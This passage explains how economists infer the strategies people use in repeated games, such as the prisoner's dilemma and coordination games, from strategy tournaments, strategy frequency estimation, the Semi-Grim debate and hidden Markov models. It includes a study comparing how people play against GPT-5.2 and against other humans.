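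Very different rules can produce the same average score. If five players start on random sides and never switch, 62.5% of groups split three against two, and their players average 40 points over 100 rounds. Another 31.25% split four against one and average 20, and in the remaining 6.25% nobody wins. The average over many groups is 31.25 points, exactly what five coin-flippers earn, although coin-flippers switch sides half the time. In a mixed population, some players' mistakes can also be gains for others. A group result near equilibrium is therefore compatible with many different sets of individual rules.

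### Little sign of improvement

Average scores hardly changed over the five weeks, and participants did not learn to switch less, although the strategies that switched least usually did best. Linde compared each participant's new strategy with their previous one. The new strategy would have done better than the old one against the previous week's strategies in only 47% of cases, even though participants could test both against those strategies as often as they liked. Against the strategies that the others submitted in the new week, it did better than the old one would have in 61% of cases. This figure is largely due to the fourth submission round, when the share was 89%. In the other three rounds, it ranged from 44% to 61%.

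Participants who tested more strategies or ran more simulations ranked higher only in the fourth submission round. One participant ran about 5,000 simulations and used a program to work out the best response to every history, which produced strategies with up to 246 if-then rules. One of these strategies won the third submission round. The others were less successful, partly because they contained mistakes and partly because they were designed to beat the previous week's opponents. Participants were poor at predicting their own success. About a third of the time they gave up their €5 for the chance of a bigger prize, but those who did so performed noticeably better only in the fourth submission round.

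This may be partly because participants were practicing against strategies that the others were about to replace. The participants who programmed strategies for 3×3 games also faced changing opponents, but in many of those games the best choice did not depend on the opponent.

### Letting the strategies compete

Linde also simulated what would happen if successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones disappeared. All 107 strategies started with equal shares of a population. In each generation, the computer played 2,000 games of 100 rounds between strategies drawn according to their shares. It then raised or lowered each strategy's share by 5% for every point its average score was above or below the population average. A strategy that scored two points above average grew by about 10% per generation.

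Within 50 generations, the average score rose from 31.5 to 38.5 points, close to the maximum of 40, and the share of rounds in which strategies switched fell from 45% to 8%. The same four strategies survived for 500 generations in all five runs.

| Surviving strategy | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| Never switch after a win; after a loss in a group of three or four, switch with probability 0.2; after a loss in a group of five, switch with probability 0.6 if you also lost at least one of the two rounds before | 61.5% |
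| Switch only after a loss in a group of five | 14.6% |
| Switch only after a loss in a group of four, or if you won alone three rounds ago | 13.5% |
| Never switch | 10.4% |

Of the surviving strategies, only the most common had won a prize in the experiment, for fifth place in the first week. The best strategies in the tournaments had profited from opponents that switched often. As those opponents died out, strategies that waited through several losses before switching did worse than ones that switched a little sooner. The "never switch" strategy's share was still falling after 500 generations, and Linde calculates that it would eventually disappear.

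The result also depends on the strategies present at the start. When Linde removed the two clusters that switched least, the rate of switching rose to about 85%, and the remaining strategies still averaged about 37.8 points. Players can coordinate well by nearly always staying or nearly always switching, as long as the others are predictable. The simulation shows which submitted rules do well together, but it does not reliably show what people learn, since the participants made almost no progress in five weeks.

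### Do submitted strategies describe ordinary play?

Prizes for rank can encourage people to gamble. Only the top five of 32 to 42 strategies earned a prize, so a participant with a steady but average strategy had nothing to lose by trying something extreme. Linde argues that participants still had a reason to score as many points as possible, because a strategy that sacrificed points to hurt its four opponents would fall behind the thirty or so strategies that were not in that game. This argument addresses sabotage but not gambling. The scores were most spread out in the last submission round, when the prizes doubled, which is consistent with gambling. But they were also widely spread in the second round, when the prizes were the same as in the first.

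The participants were also unusual because they were able students, had more programming experience than most undergraduates, and were willing to spend weeks on the task. Their strategies may differ from those of people who find such rules hard to write, and Romero and Rosokha's experiments have the same limitation. The 180 strategies also come from a single group whose members kept responding to one another's submissions, so they provide little evidence of how common each rule would be in another group.

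Having weeks to think may matter less than it seems, since three of the four surviving strategies came from the first submission round, when participants had played only 20 rounds and had a single session to write their rules. But even without the extra time, writing a strategy differs from ordinary play, because a submitted strategy has to work against every possible group, while someone who plays repeatedly with the same people can adjust to them. In experiments by Bottazzi and Devetag, groups of five who played 100 rounds together coordinated better than they would have by choosing at random. Linde's participants did only slightly better than random with their submitted strategies. Some of what people do in ordinary play may therefore be missing from the rules they write down. Linde's participants did not play the long game themselves, so their strategies can't be compared with their own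 choices in it.

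## Estimating the mix of rules in a group from its choices

Linde's participants submitted their rules, but in most experiments people only play, so a researcher who wants to know how common each rule is must infer it from their choices. The usual tool is a finite mixture model. It assumes that each person in a group belongs to one of a limited number of types, but the researcher can't observe which one. The researcher works out what each type would choose, then looks for the mixture of types that makes the observed choices most probable.

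Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson brought these models into experimental economics in 1994 and 1995. They studied one-off games and defined types by how far each type reasoned about its opponents. In 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using strategies such as Tit-for-Tat as the types. Their strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) became the standard way to analyse choices in that game, according to Dvorak's *stratEst* (2020).

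### How well a rule fits one person

If people never made mistakes, a single unexpected choice would rule out a strategy for good. SFEM therefore assumes that people tremble. In every round, they follow their rule with probability 1 − e and make the other choice with probability e. If a person's choices match a rule in M rounds and differ from it in X rounds, the probability of the whole record under that rule is

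```
(1 − e)^M × e^X
```

The analyst works out what the rule prescribes in each round from the moves both players actually made so far, including any slips.

The opponent in the earlier example played C, C, D, C, D, C. Suppose a person responded with C, C, C, D, D, D. Suppose also that e is 0.05 and the four rules below are equally common.

| Rule | Matches | Mismatches | Probability of this record under the rule | Probability that the person uses the rule |
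|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 5 | 1 | 0.0387 | 4.8% |
| Grim | 6 | 0 | 0.7351 | 90.5% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 5 | 1 | 0.0387 | 4.8% |

The last column is each rule's probability divided by the sum of all four, 0.8126. Each additional mismatch with a rule makes the record 19 times less probable under that rule, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. If people made mistakes in 20% of rounds, the factor would be 4, and the probability of Grim would fall to 66%.

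The result also depends on which rules the analyst includes. If the analyst adds 2-Tits-for-1-Tat, which makes the same choices as Grim against this opponent, and treats all five rules as equally common, Grim's probability drops to 47%.

### From one person to the group

The analyst rarely knows in advance how common each rule is, so SFEM estimates the shares and the error rate together, by maximising

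```
log L = Σ_i log [ Σ_k p_k × (1 − e)^M_ik × e^X_ik ]
```

Here p_k is the share of the group that uses rule k, M_ik is the number of rounds in which person i's choice matches that rule, and X_ik is the number in which it does not. The inner sum covers all the rules on the list, because the analyst does not know which one the person uses, and the outer sum covers all the people. The standard version assumes that everyone trembles at the same rate and that each person keeps the same rule in every supergame in the data.

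Suppose ten people meet the opponent above. Five respond as Grim would (C, C, C, D, D, D), three as Tit-for-Tat would (C, C, C, D, C, D), and two always cooperate. The analyst starts by giving each of the four rules a share of 25%, with e fixed at 0.05, and calculates each person's probabilities as in the table. Averaging these over the ten people gives new shares of about 47% for Grim, 30% for Tit-for-Tat, 20% for Always Cooperate and 4% for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Repeating the calculation with the new shares gives about 50%, 29%, 20% and 0.4%. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift's share shrinks towards zero because the rule is nobody's best match. The new shares also change the estimates for individuals. In the second calculation, the probability that someone who played C, C, C, D, D, D uses Grim rises from 90% to 96%, because Grim is common in this group.

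This procedure is the expectation-maximization algorithm. Dvorak's stratEst, a free package for the statistical language R, uses it and also updates the error rate in each pass. The algorithm can get stuck on a mixture that is better than any similar one but not the best overall, so the package starts it from many random points. Users enter each strategy as a finite automaton, so they don't have to write new code for every rule.

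When it estimates the shares, the package can also estimate whether characteristics such as age predict which rule a person uses. Assigning everyone to their most likely rule first and then comparing the groups would underestimate the differences, because wrongly assigned people make the groups look more alike.

### Estimates for the prisoner's dilemma

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment had 266 participants and six versions of the game. The payoffs were the same as in their later study, except that R, the reward for joint cooperation, could also be 40. Their list of candidate rules was Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grim, Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and the two-round punisher T2. They used only supergames that began after a participant had played 110 rounds, when behavior was more likely to have settled.

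The table gives estimates from the same data by Bland, in the online chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*.

| Continuation probability | R | Always Defect | Always Cooperate | Grim | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | T2 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 83% | 2% | 2% | 9% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 8% | 5% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 49% | 8% | 4% | 33% | 4% | 2% | 9% |
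| 3/4 | 32 | 59% | 2% | 3% | 31% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 12% | 27% | 22% | 30% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 2% | 11% | 14% | 46% | 6% | 21% | 3% |

As cooperation becomes more rewarding, fewer people use Always Defect and more use cooperative rules. Tit-for-Tat is the most common cooperative rule in every game. The shares of the individual cooperative rules are much less certain than their combined share. In the last game, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 10 points for Grim, 11 for T2 and 12 for Tit-for-Tat, because people who nearly always cooperate with one another reveal little about how they would punish defection.

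Bland used a Bayesian version of the method, which combines the data with a starting assumption. The assumption treated all six rules alike, so it pulled every share towards one sixth. For the first game, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that Always Defect had a 92% share and that four other rules had none. Bland estimated 83% for Always Defect and about 2% for each of those four. Shares as small as 2% in the table are therefore no evidence that anyone used the rule.

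SFEM compares the rules on the list with one another, so it can assign a person to a rule that fits badly. One participant in the first game defected in 13 of 25 choices. Always Defect matches those 13 choices, Always Cooperate matches the other 12, and the other four rules match 5 to 11. With the shares and error rate in the first row of the table, the formula gives a probability of more than 99% that this person follows Always Defect, even though that rule matches only about half of the choices.

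A person who contradicts every rule so often might be making many more mistakes than others. If this participant's error rate were near one half, the 25 choices would be almost uninformative, and the probability of Always Defect would fall back towards 83%, the rule's share of the whole group. Assuming a single error rate for everyone therefore overstates how much careless people's choices reveal and understates it for careful people.

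Bland's chapter also describes a version in which each person has their own error rate, drawn from a distribution that the analyst estimates along with the shares. The formula then averages the probability of a person's record over the error rates they might have. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, this changed each share by less than four percentage points, so careless individuals do not seem to have distorted the estimates much. Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, compared 60 plausible versions of the model. The selected version had six strategies and let the distribution of error rates differ between strategies.

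### How noisy games changed the list

The 2011 list has no rule that lets a first defection pass and punishes a second, so someone who plays this way would have to be classified as an unconditional cooperator or as a Tit-for-Tat player who makes mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues added such rules in their games with random errors, partly because of what participants wrote in a questionnaire at the end of the session. Some participants also reported defecting first to exploit a patient partner. Others cooperated once and then defected, hoping that the partner would blame the computer's errors. The final list of 20 strategies included rules for both approaches.

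An estimated 65% of participants in the noisy games used strategies that depend on more than the previous round, compared with 28% in games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies were Tit-for-2-Tats, a version of it that punishes twice, and versions of Grim that start punishing only after two or three rounds with a defection. No strategy had a share above 30% in any version of the game. The analysis used the choices people intended, so the computer's reversals did not count as trembles.

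Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They created three groups of 20 computer players with known strategies and had each play four supergames of 5, 11, 8 and 9 rounds. The estimated shares were consistent with the true ones, so 33 choices per player can be enough to estimate the mixture when every player's rule is on the list. The test does not cover players whose rule is missing from the list. Every strategy on the list punishes for at most two rounds or forever, so people who punish for, say, four rounds may count as Grim players, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out.

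### A cost for each additional rule

Adding rules to a list never worsens the best fit, even if the extra rules only capture chance patterns in the data. Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, therefore included a rule only if it improved the fit enough to justify adding it.

In one trust game experiment, players A and B each started every round with 40 cents. A could keep the 40 cents or send them to B. If A sent them, the amount doubled, and B either kept the whole $1.20 or returned half, leaving both players with 60 cents. The 56 participants each played 20 supergames in which each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, then 20 that lasted exactly five rounds.

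Engle-Warnick and Slonim counted a supergame as explained only if a finite automaton reproduced all of the player's choices, rather than estimating an error rate. They considered 18 automata for player A and 32 for player B, and searched for the set that explained the most supergames. Each additional automaton had to raise the number explained by at least 5% of all supergames. They chose this threshold by simulating players with known strategies who sometimes made mistakes. They selected the automata using half of the sessions and checked them on the other half, where each automaton again had to explain at least 5% of supergames that no other automaton in the set explained.

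In the games with a random end, one automaton was enough for player A. It sends the money until B keeps it once, and never sends again. This counterpart of Grim explained 202 of 280 supergames (72%), and 67% of those in the sessions held back for testing. Adding the best second automaton would have explained only 9 more supergames, below the threshold of 14. For player B, the set contained three automata. The most common one returns the money unless A sent nothing in the previous round, in which case it keeps it.

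The test on the other sessions mattered most for player B in the five-round games. Six automata explained 266 of 275 supergames, but a set that large failed the test, so Engle-Warnick and Slonim ended up with three, which explained 196 (71%). One always returns the money, and the other two start keeping it in the third or fourth round.

The 72% for the Grim-like rule overstates the evidence that player A punishes, because always sending the money explains 170 of the same 280 supergames. No second automaton explains more than 9 supergames that the Grim-like rule doesn't, so at least 161 supergames fit both rules. That leaves at most 41 supergames, about 15% of the total, that fit the Grim-like rule but not always sending.

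This method lets a person use a different rule in each supergame, which the standard version of SFEM does not. But one mistake makes a whole supergame count against the rule the person was following, so the method suits only short games. Engle-Warnick and Slonim also tried a model that allows for errors. In simulations, it could not recover the strategies they had used to generate the data, because supergames of about five rounds contained too little information.

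A Bayesian analysis can treat the number of rules as unknown, so the analyst doesn't have to set a fixed penalty for adding rules. Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, developed such a method, which infers from choices how many automata a group uses and what they are like. Researchers who use SFEM often rely instead on the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model by how well it fits, minus a penalty for each quantity it estimates.

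### Playing against an AI or a person

In a 2026 study that Anwar and Georgalos summarise, Kasberger and colleagues used SFEM to compare people with programs that learn by trial and error which choices earn higher payoffs. The programs rarely used Grim in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They sustained cooperation with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and with a rule people hardly ever use, which changes its move after every round.

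In Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, 234 people each played seven supergames with a continuation probability of 0.8. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the lone cooperator nothing. Three groups played against GPT-5.2. The first could not send it messages, the second could before the first round of each supergame, and the third could before every round. A fourth group played against other people and could exchange messages before every round. Participants knew when they were facing an AI, which had no memory of earlier supergames.

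| Estimate for the human participants | AI, no messages | AI, messages before first round | AI, messages before every round | Human, messages before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Always Defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always Cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
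| T2 | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Error rate | 16.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Rounds that follow a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 28.5% |

The clearest result is that Always Defect almost disappears when people can send messages. Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without messages, 84% with messages before the first round only, and 85% with messages before every round. SFEM can identify Always Defect reliably because that rule differs from the other five from the first round onwards.

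Only the rounds in the last row of the table help tell those five rules apart. Each participant made 30 choices, but in the two groups that exchanged messages with the AI, only about five of those choices followed a defection.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The difference in Tit-for-Tat between the last two groups is large and statistically significant. The difference in Always Cooperate is 25 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 52. The four rules that respond to defection still have a combined share of 54% among people who played the AI, compared with 80% among those who played a human. The data therefore support a shift away from Tit-for-Tat more strongly than a general move to unconditional cooperation. The two groups also took part at different universities, and those who played the AI had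 120 seconds for each exchange of messages instead of 40.

The list of rules creates a further problem because none of them except Always Defect defects first. When people could message the AI before every round, cooperation broke down in 32% of supergames, and the human was the first to defect in 95% of those. People who always defect can explain only a small part of this, so in roughly a quarter of all supergames the model has to treat the participant's first defection as a mistake. Some people may have planned it, as many of Romero and Rosokha's participants did. Anwar and Georgalos tried lists that included random play and Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, but reported the list that scored best on the Bayesian information criterion.

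The list also lacks rules such as Tit-for-2-Tats. Anwar and Georgalos based their design on a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played one another and saw signals of each other's choices that were wrong 10% of the time. Dvorak and Fehrler used a list of 24 strategies and estimated that at least 94% of participants who could exchange messages every round used lenient, forgiving ones. In the newer study, someone who would overlook one defection but not two could easily be counted as an unconditional cooperator.

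Anwar and Georgalos also applied SFEM to the AI's own choices. Tit-for-Tat had a share of 90% when there were no messages, 47% when messages came before the first round and 64% when they came before every round. Grim's shares in the same three conditions were 8%, 43% and 0%. The AI was the same model throughout and nearly always opened with cooperation, so they attribute the variation to the different situations its human partners created, although the messages may also have influenced the AI. If different histories can shift the estimate for the same player by about 40 points, they may also account for part of the differences between the groups of people.

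## Whether people follow fixed rules with mistakes or randomise

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from the same data, as Romero and Rosokha point out. In one version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, 44 people played with a continuation probability of 3/4 and a reward of 48 points for joint cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55% of them used Tit-for-Tat. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, estimated that 90% used Semi-Grim, a rule that leaves some choices to chance.

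Researchers disagree about how to interpret irregular choices. Suppose someone usually punishes a defection but occasionally lets one pass. SFEM treats the exceptions as mistakes in following a fixed rule. In Breitmoser's model, the person may instead be randomising, punishing each defection with some probability. A Tit-for-Tat player who slips in 3% of rounds will almost certainly punish the next defection, while a Semi-Grim player, by Breitmoser's estimate, will let nearly one in four pass.

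### Semi-Grim and its lookalikes

A Semi-Grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. If only one player defected, the Semi-Grim player cooperates with probability α, regardless of which one it was. The rule does not cover the first round. The last row of the table gives average behavior in the second halves of sessions across 12 experiments that Backhaus and Breitmoser pooled.

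| Chance of cooperating | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Semi-Grim | 100% | α | α | 0% |
| Semi-Grim with Breitmoser's estimate of α | 100% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Average over 12 experiments | 97% | 33% | 38% | 4% |

The averages look like Semi-Grim, but a group of people with different fixed rules could produce them too. Suppose three people in ten play Always Cooperate, three play Tit-for-Tat and four play Grim, and each person meets every situation their rule can lead to once. After mutual cooperation, all ten cooperate. When only the partner has defected, the three Always Cooperate players cooperate and the others defect (30% cooperation). Only the seven Tit-for-Tat and Grim players can have defected alone, and the three who play Tit-for-Tat then cooperate (43%). After mutual defection,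 nobody cooperates.

Fixed rules that look back more than one round can also look random. One of Romero and Rosokha's participants built a plan to cooperate for one round after the partner had cooperated twice in a row while the participant defected, and to defect otherwise. In simulated play, this plan cooperated about 31% of the time when only the participant had defected in the previous round, although it involved no randomness.

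Mistakes by Grim players cannot explain the averages if mistakes are equally likely in every situation. A Grim player who cooperated in 30% of rounds after a one-sided outcome would be making mistakes 30% of the time, and so would cooperate only 70% of the time after mutual cooperation. Backhaus and Breitmoser use this difference to separate fixed rules with mistakes from randomising rules. Detecting it in one person's record requires many one-sided outcomes, which are rare. A Semi-Grim player with α = 0.23 who meets three of them has a 46% chance of defecting after all three, as a Grim player making no mistakes would.

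### The case for randomising

Breitmoser re-analysed the second halves of four experiments, with 748 participants, 18 versions of the game and about 37,000 decisions. To check whether the averages came from a mixture of other rules, Breitmoser estimated the shares of six flexible rules, each with one probability fitted to the data. The flexible version of Tit-for-Tat, for example, always defects after the partner alone has defected, but cooperates with a probability of at least 1/2 after the player alone has defected. A mixture of flexible versions of Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and Always Cooperate could have produced the same averages without any Semi-Grim players, but Semi-Grim's estimated share was over half in 15 of the 18 versions. Across the six versions in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, its share ranged from 30% to 90% and was highest in the disputed version.

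Breitmoser also offered a theoretical reason for people to play this way. When the continuation probability is high enough, there are equilibria in which both players follow a Semi-Grim pattern and each player's randomising leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every situation. Players who misremember the last round then lose nothing by it. With Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs, such equilibria exist when

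```
δ ≥ (50 + 25 − 12 − R) / (50 − 12)
```

The threshold is about 0.82 for R = 32 and 0.39 for R = 48, above the 0.72 and 0.08 at which cooperation can first be an equilibrium. In the four experiments, first-round cooperation became common at about this threshold. But the theory also implies that, in an equilibrium of this kind, players should cooperate less after mutual cooperation as games get longer, because otherwise a partner who expects a long game would no longer be indifferent. In the experiments, people cooperated more after mutual cooperation as games got longer.

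Backhaus and Breitmoser extended the analysis to 32 versions of the game, with more than 1,900 participants and almost 145,000 decisions. In one test, they looked at people who had cooperated while their partner defected. Every common fixed rule except Always Cooperate requires these people to defect next. Of the 448 people who had been in this position at least five times in the second half of a session, only 141 cooperated at a rate significantly different from 50%. This is weak evidence of randomising, because a person with exactly five such rounds had to make the same choice in all of them to count as different from 50%, so a Grim player who cooperated once by mistake would not have counted.

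Backhaus and Breitmoser's stronger evidence comes from comparing models. They favoured the fixed rules by trying nine mixtures of them for each version of the game and keeping the one that fitted best, with no penalty for the search. Some of these mixtures allowed people to randomise in the first round. The competing model was a single mixture of Always Defect and two types whose probabilities of cooperating could take any value. They scored the models with a version of the Bayesian information criterion that also penalises a model for sorting people poorly into types. The randomising model scored better by about 1,100 points in the first halves of sessions and 2,000 in the second halves.

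Backhaus and Breitmoser also assigned each person to the single rule that fitted best. With only fixed rules available, 43% of people were closest to Grim or Tit-for-Tat. When they added two Semi-Grim rules, 61% of people were closest to one of those, and only 13% to Grim or Tit-for-Tat. These assignments assumed that people make mistakes in 1% of rounds, which counts heavily against any fixed rule. Bland estimated mistake rates of 3% to 14% for the 2011 experiment. With an assumed rate of 3%, 52% of people were closest to a Semi-Grim rule. The comparison of models does not depend on this assumption, because it estimated the mistake rate from the data.

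In the version of their study published in 2026, Backhaus and Breitmoser describe three types of people. Defectors nearly always defect. Cautious and strong cooperators differ in how often they cooperate in the first round but respond similarly after that. Changing the payoffs or the length of the game mainly changes how many people belong to each type. Backhaus and Breitmoser regard randomising as the best description an observer can give of people's choices, even though people experience those choices as deliberate.

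### The case for fixed rules

Dal Bó and Fréchette find that much play is regular enough to explain without assuming that people randomise. In their survey, five fixed rules (Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Suspicious Tit-for-Tat) account for 84% of the choices in supergames longer than one round, without allowing for mistakes. This assumes that each person may use a different rule in each supergame.

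Long records are the most useful for telling fixed rules from randomising, because each one-sided outcome gives a randomising player another chance to depart from a fixed rule. After five such outcomes, a Semi-Grim player with α = 0.3 has only a 17% chance of having defected every time, as Grim requires. But many supergames consist entirely of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where Semi-Grim makes the same choices as Grim or Tit-for-Tat. Backhaus and Breitmoser also object that picking the best rule after seeing each supergame makes a good fit easy, even though nobody could have predicted which rule the person would use next.

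Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment in which participants wrote down plans provides a more direct test. Suppose a participant cooperates while the partner defects, and in the next round defects while the partner cooperates. Tit-for-Tat now requires the participant to cooperate and Grim requires defection, while a Semi-Grim player cooperates with probability α. After this history, participants who had chosen Grim mostly defected and those who had chosen Tit-for-Tat mostly cooperated. If they had all been playing Semi-Grim with a similar α, their written plans would not have predicted their choices. However, the screen showed participants where their choices departed from their plans, which may have encouraged them to follow the plans more closely.

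### Letting participants set the probabilities

Romero and Rosokha let people build randomisation into their strategies, so they did not have to infer it from choices. Their 124 participants set one probability of cooperating for the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With whole percentages, this allows about 10.5 billion strategies.

The sessions had much the same three phases as Dal Bó and Fréchette's, with a continuation probability of 0.95. Participants played ten supergames in the ordinary way, then ten in which they could overrule their strategy, then 20 in which the computer played it for them. They could then revise the strategy before the computer played a final 20. During ordinary play, they had to press the key for their partner's last move before each new round, so that nobody would overlook a defection.

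Romero and Rosokha grouped the final strategies by similarity. The table shows the typical member of each of the five largest groups and its percentage chance of cooperating in each situation.

| Group | People | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Tit-for-Tat | 27 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Close to Grim | 24 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
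| Mixed Tit-for-Tat | 21 | 100 | 95 | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Similar chance in every situation | 16 | 44 | 42 | 35 | 41 | 32 |
| Close to Always Defect | 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two thirds of the participants (67%) built strategies that randomised in at least one situation that could arise. Another 37 people (30%) built exactly Tit-for-Tat, Grim or Always Defect, out of billions of possible strategies. Nobody built Semi-Grim, and Romero and Rosokha found only 10 people whose strategies matched it even when each probability could be off by up to 25 percentage points. Many of those who randomised after rounds in which only one player cooperated were more willing to cooperate if they had been the one to defect, so they kept some of Tit-for-Tat's reciprocity.

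The way participants entered their strategies may have exaggerated how much they randomised. They set each probability with a slider, and 99 of its 101 positions produce a random choice. Someone who wanted to forgive one defection but not two could not enter that rule, and might have chosen a probability instead. Romero and Rosokha therefore ran further sessions in which participants first chose between a fixed and a random rule and could base it on the last eight rounds. At the same continuation probability, the share of participants who randomised at all fell from 67% to 53%, a drop that could be due to chance. The average randomness of the choices roughly halved, a statistically significant change.

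### How estimation found a rule that nobody built

Romero and Rosokha could test the estimation methods because they knew every participant's strategy. They applied each method only to the choices from the last 20 supergames. SFEM with the 20 fixed rules of Fudenberg and colleagues correctly found that Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Defect were the most common. It assigned people who randomised slightly to the nearest fixed rule, and it overestimated Tit-for-Tat because the 20 rules included no mixed version of it. With Breitmoser's six flexible rules, the estimate for Semi-Grim was 35%, the highest of the six.

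Semi-Grim could fit so many people because it makes few distinctive predictions. About 80% of the rounds followed mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where it predicts the same choices as Tit-for-Tat and Grim. In the other 20%, its probability of cooperating is a free parameter that can be fitted to the data. Breitmoser's rules also ignore the first round, so Semi-Grim can fit people whether they open with cooperation or defection. The participants the method classified as Semi-Grim included one who had built Grim exactly, one with a slightly random Tit-for-Tat and one who almost always defected.

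A true Grim player who goes through ten rounds of mutual defection looks like a Semi-Grim player under Breitmoser's method. The flexible version of Grim on Breitmoser's list always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates with a single probability after anything else. The estimate of this probability was 24%, because the rule was fitted to people who randomised a lot. A true Grim player defects after all ten rounds of mutual defection. The probability of this is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, under the flexible Grim rule, but close to 100% under Semi-Grim.

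Estimates of the flexible rules also depend on which other rules are included in the analysis. When Romero and Rosokha removed two rules that a statistical criterion judged unnecessary, the estimated probability in the flexible Grim rule dropped from 24% to 2.5%. The rule also described a mostly different group of people, with only two participants counted as Grim players in both analyses.

Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that the false Semi-Grim players appear because many participants built strategies that were not on the list, so the method had to assign them to one that was. They simulated groups of 50 players who followed familiar fixed rules, in the proportions reported for 17 versions of the game. Their method misclassified a group as Semi-Grim players in only 1.6% of cases. This supports the method if real people follow rules on the list, but Romero and Rosokha's participants often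 did not.

Backhaus and Breitmoser's objection that hedging changes people's strategies also applies here, because participants had to commit to each strategy for 20 supergames. In Romero and Rosokha's opening phase, participants cooperated in 35% of rounds after their partner alone had defected and in about 45% after they alone had defected, which is close to Semi-Grim. Cooperation after the partner alone had defected fell to 17% when the computer first played their strategies, and to 12% in the final 20 supergames. Romero and Rosokha suggest that the stakes, the time to think and continued learning all contributed to the fall. If so, the absence of Semi-Grim from the submitted strategies is weaker evidence about ordinary play, but it is still strong evidence that the estimation method can find Semi-Grim where there is none.

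### The drift towards fixed rules

Most participants who had built a fixed strategy kept it. Between the two stages in which the computer played, only 8 of the 38 people with fixed strategies revised them, compared with 67 of the 84 who randomised. Of the people who revised, 48 made their strategies less random and 24 made them more so. The less random strategies also generally earned more when Romero and Rosokha played all the strategies against one another, and those close to Grim and Tit-for-Tat earned the most.

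Romero and Rosokha then simulated what would happen if people kept revising in the same way. About 90% of the simulated strategies ended up close to Tit-for-Tat, Grim or Always Defect, in nearly equal shares. The simulation assumes that everyone learns alike and extrapolates from how 124 people changed their strategies during a single session. The actual revisions are better evidence, and they suggest that some of the randomising came from people who had not yet settled on a rule.

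### People who switch between rules

Someone who changes rules during a session can also look like a person who randomises. A hidden Markov model allows for this by assuming that each person is in one of several states, each with its own rule, and that the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The analyst sees only the choices, and uses them to estimate which rules people use and how often they switch.

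*Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) applied such a model to 60 students who each played one of two games for 200 rounds. In one game, both players choose left or right. The first player wins one point from the second if both choose left and two points if both choose right. Otherwise, no points change hands. In equilibrium, each player chooses left with probability 2/3. The students played each other for 23 rounds, then the computer replaced their opponents without their knowledge and followed the equilibrium strategy. Left and right then earned the same on average, so the students had no incentive to follow any particular rule.

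The model had four states: playing the equilibrium probabilities, choosing each side half the time, always choosing left and always choosing right. People switched between states slowly. The estimates imply that in the long run they would spend more than half their time in the 50–50 state, less than 17% in the equilibrium state, and over 30% choosing only left or only right. People who had been choosing only one side tended to switch directly to the other side rather than to a random rule.

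Counting how often a player makes each choice would miss non-random patterns in the order of those choices. One student chose left in 61 of the last 100 rounds, which is compatible with the equilibrium probability of 2/3. But a test of how often the student switched sides implies only about three unbroken runs of the same choice, while random choices would have produced about 49.

Backhaus and Breitmoser tested whether fixed rules could explain play in the prisoner's dilemma if people sometimes switched rules. Their models allowed people to change rules between supergames, either at random or with probabilities that depended on their previous rule. The table shows the scores of the best-fitting models, where lower is better.

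| Model | First halves of sessions | Second halves of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps one fixed rule | 25,710 | 22,462 |
| Each person draws a fixed rule at random for every supergame | 27,805 | 26,533 |
| Each person may change fixed rules, depending on the previous one | 25,308 | 22,747 |
| Always Defect and two randomising types | 24,202 | 20,410 |

The model in which people draw a new rule for every supergame fits worst, so people are fairly consistent from one supergame to the next. Gradual switching improves the fit in the first halves but not in the second, as expected if people try several rules and then settle on one. Both kinds of switching fit worse than the randomising types. But these models let people switch only between supergames, so someone who switches rules partway through a long game could still look random. A hidden Markov model also requires the analyst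 to choose the rules that people may switch between, and Shachat and colleagues included only four.

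## Finding rules without a list drawn up in advance

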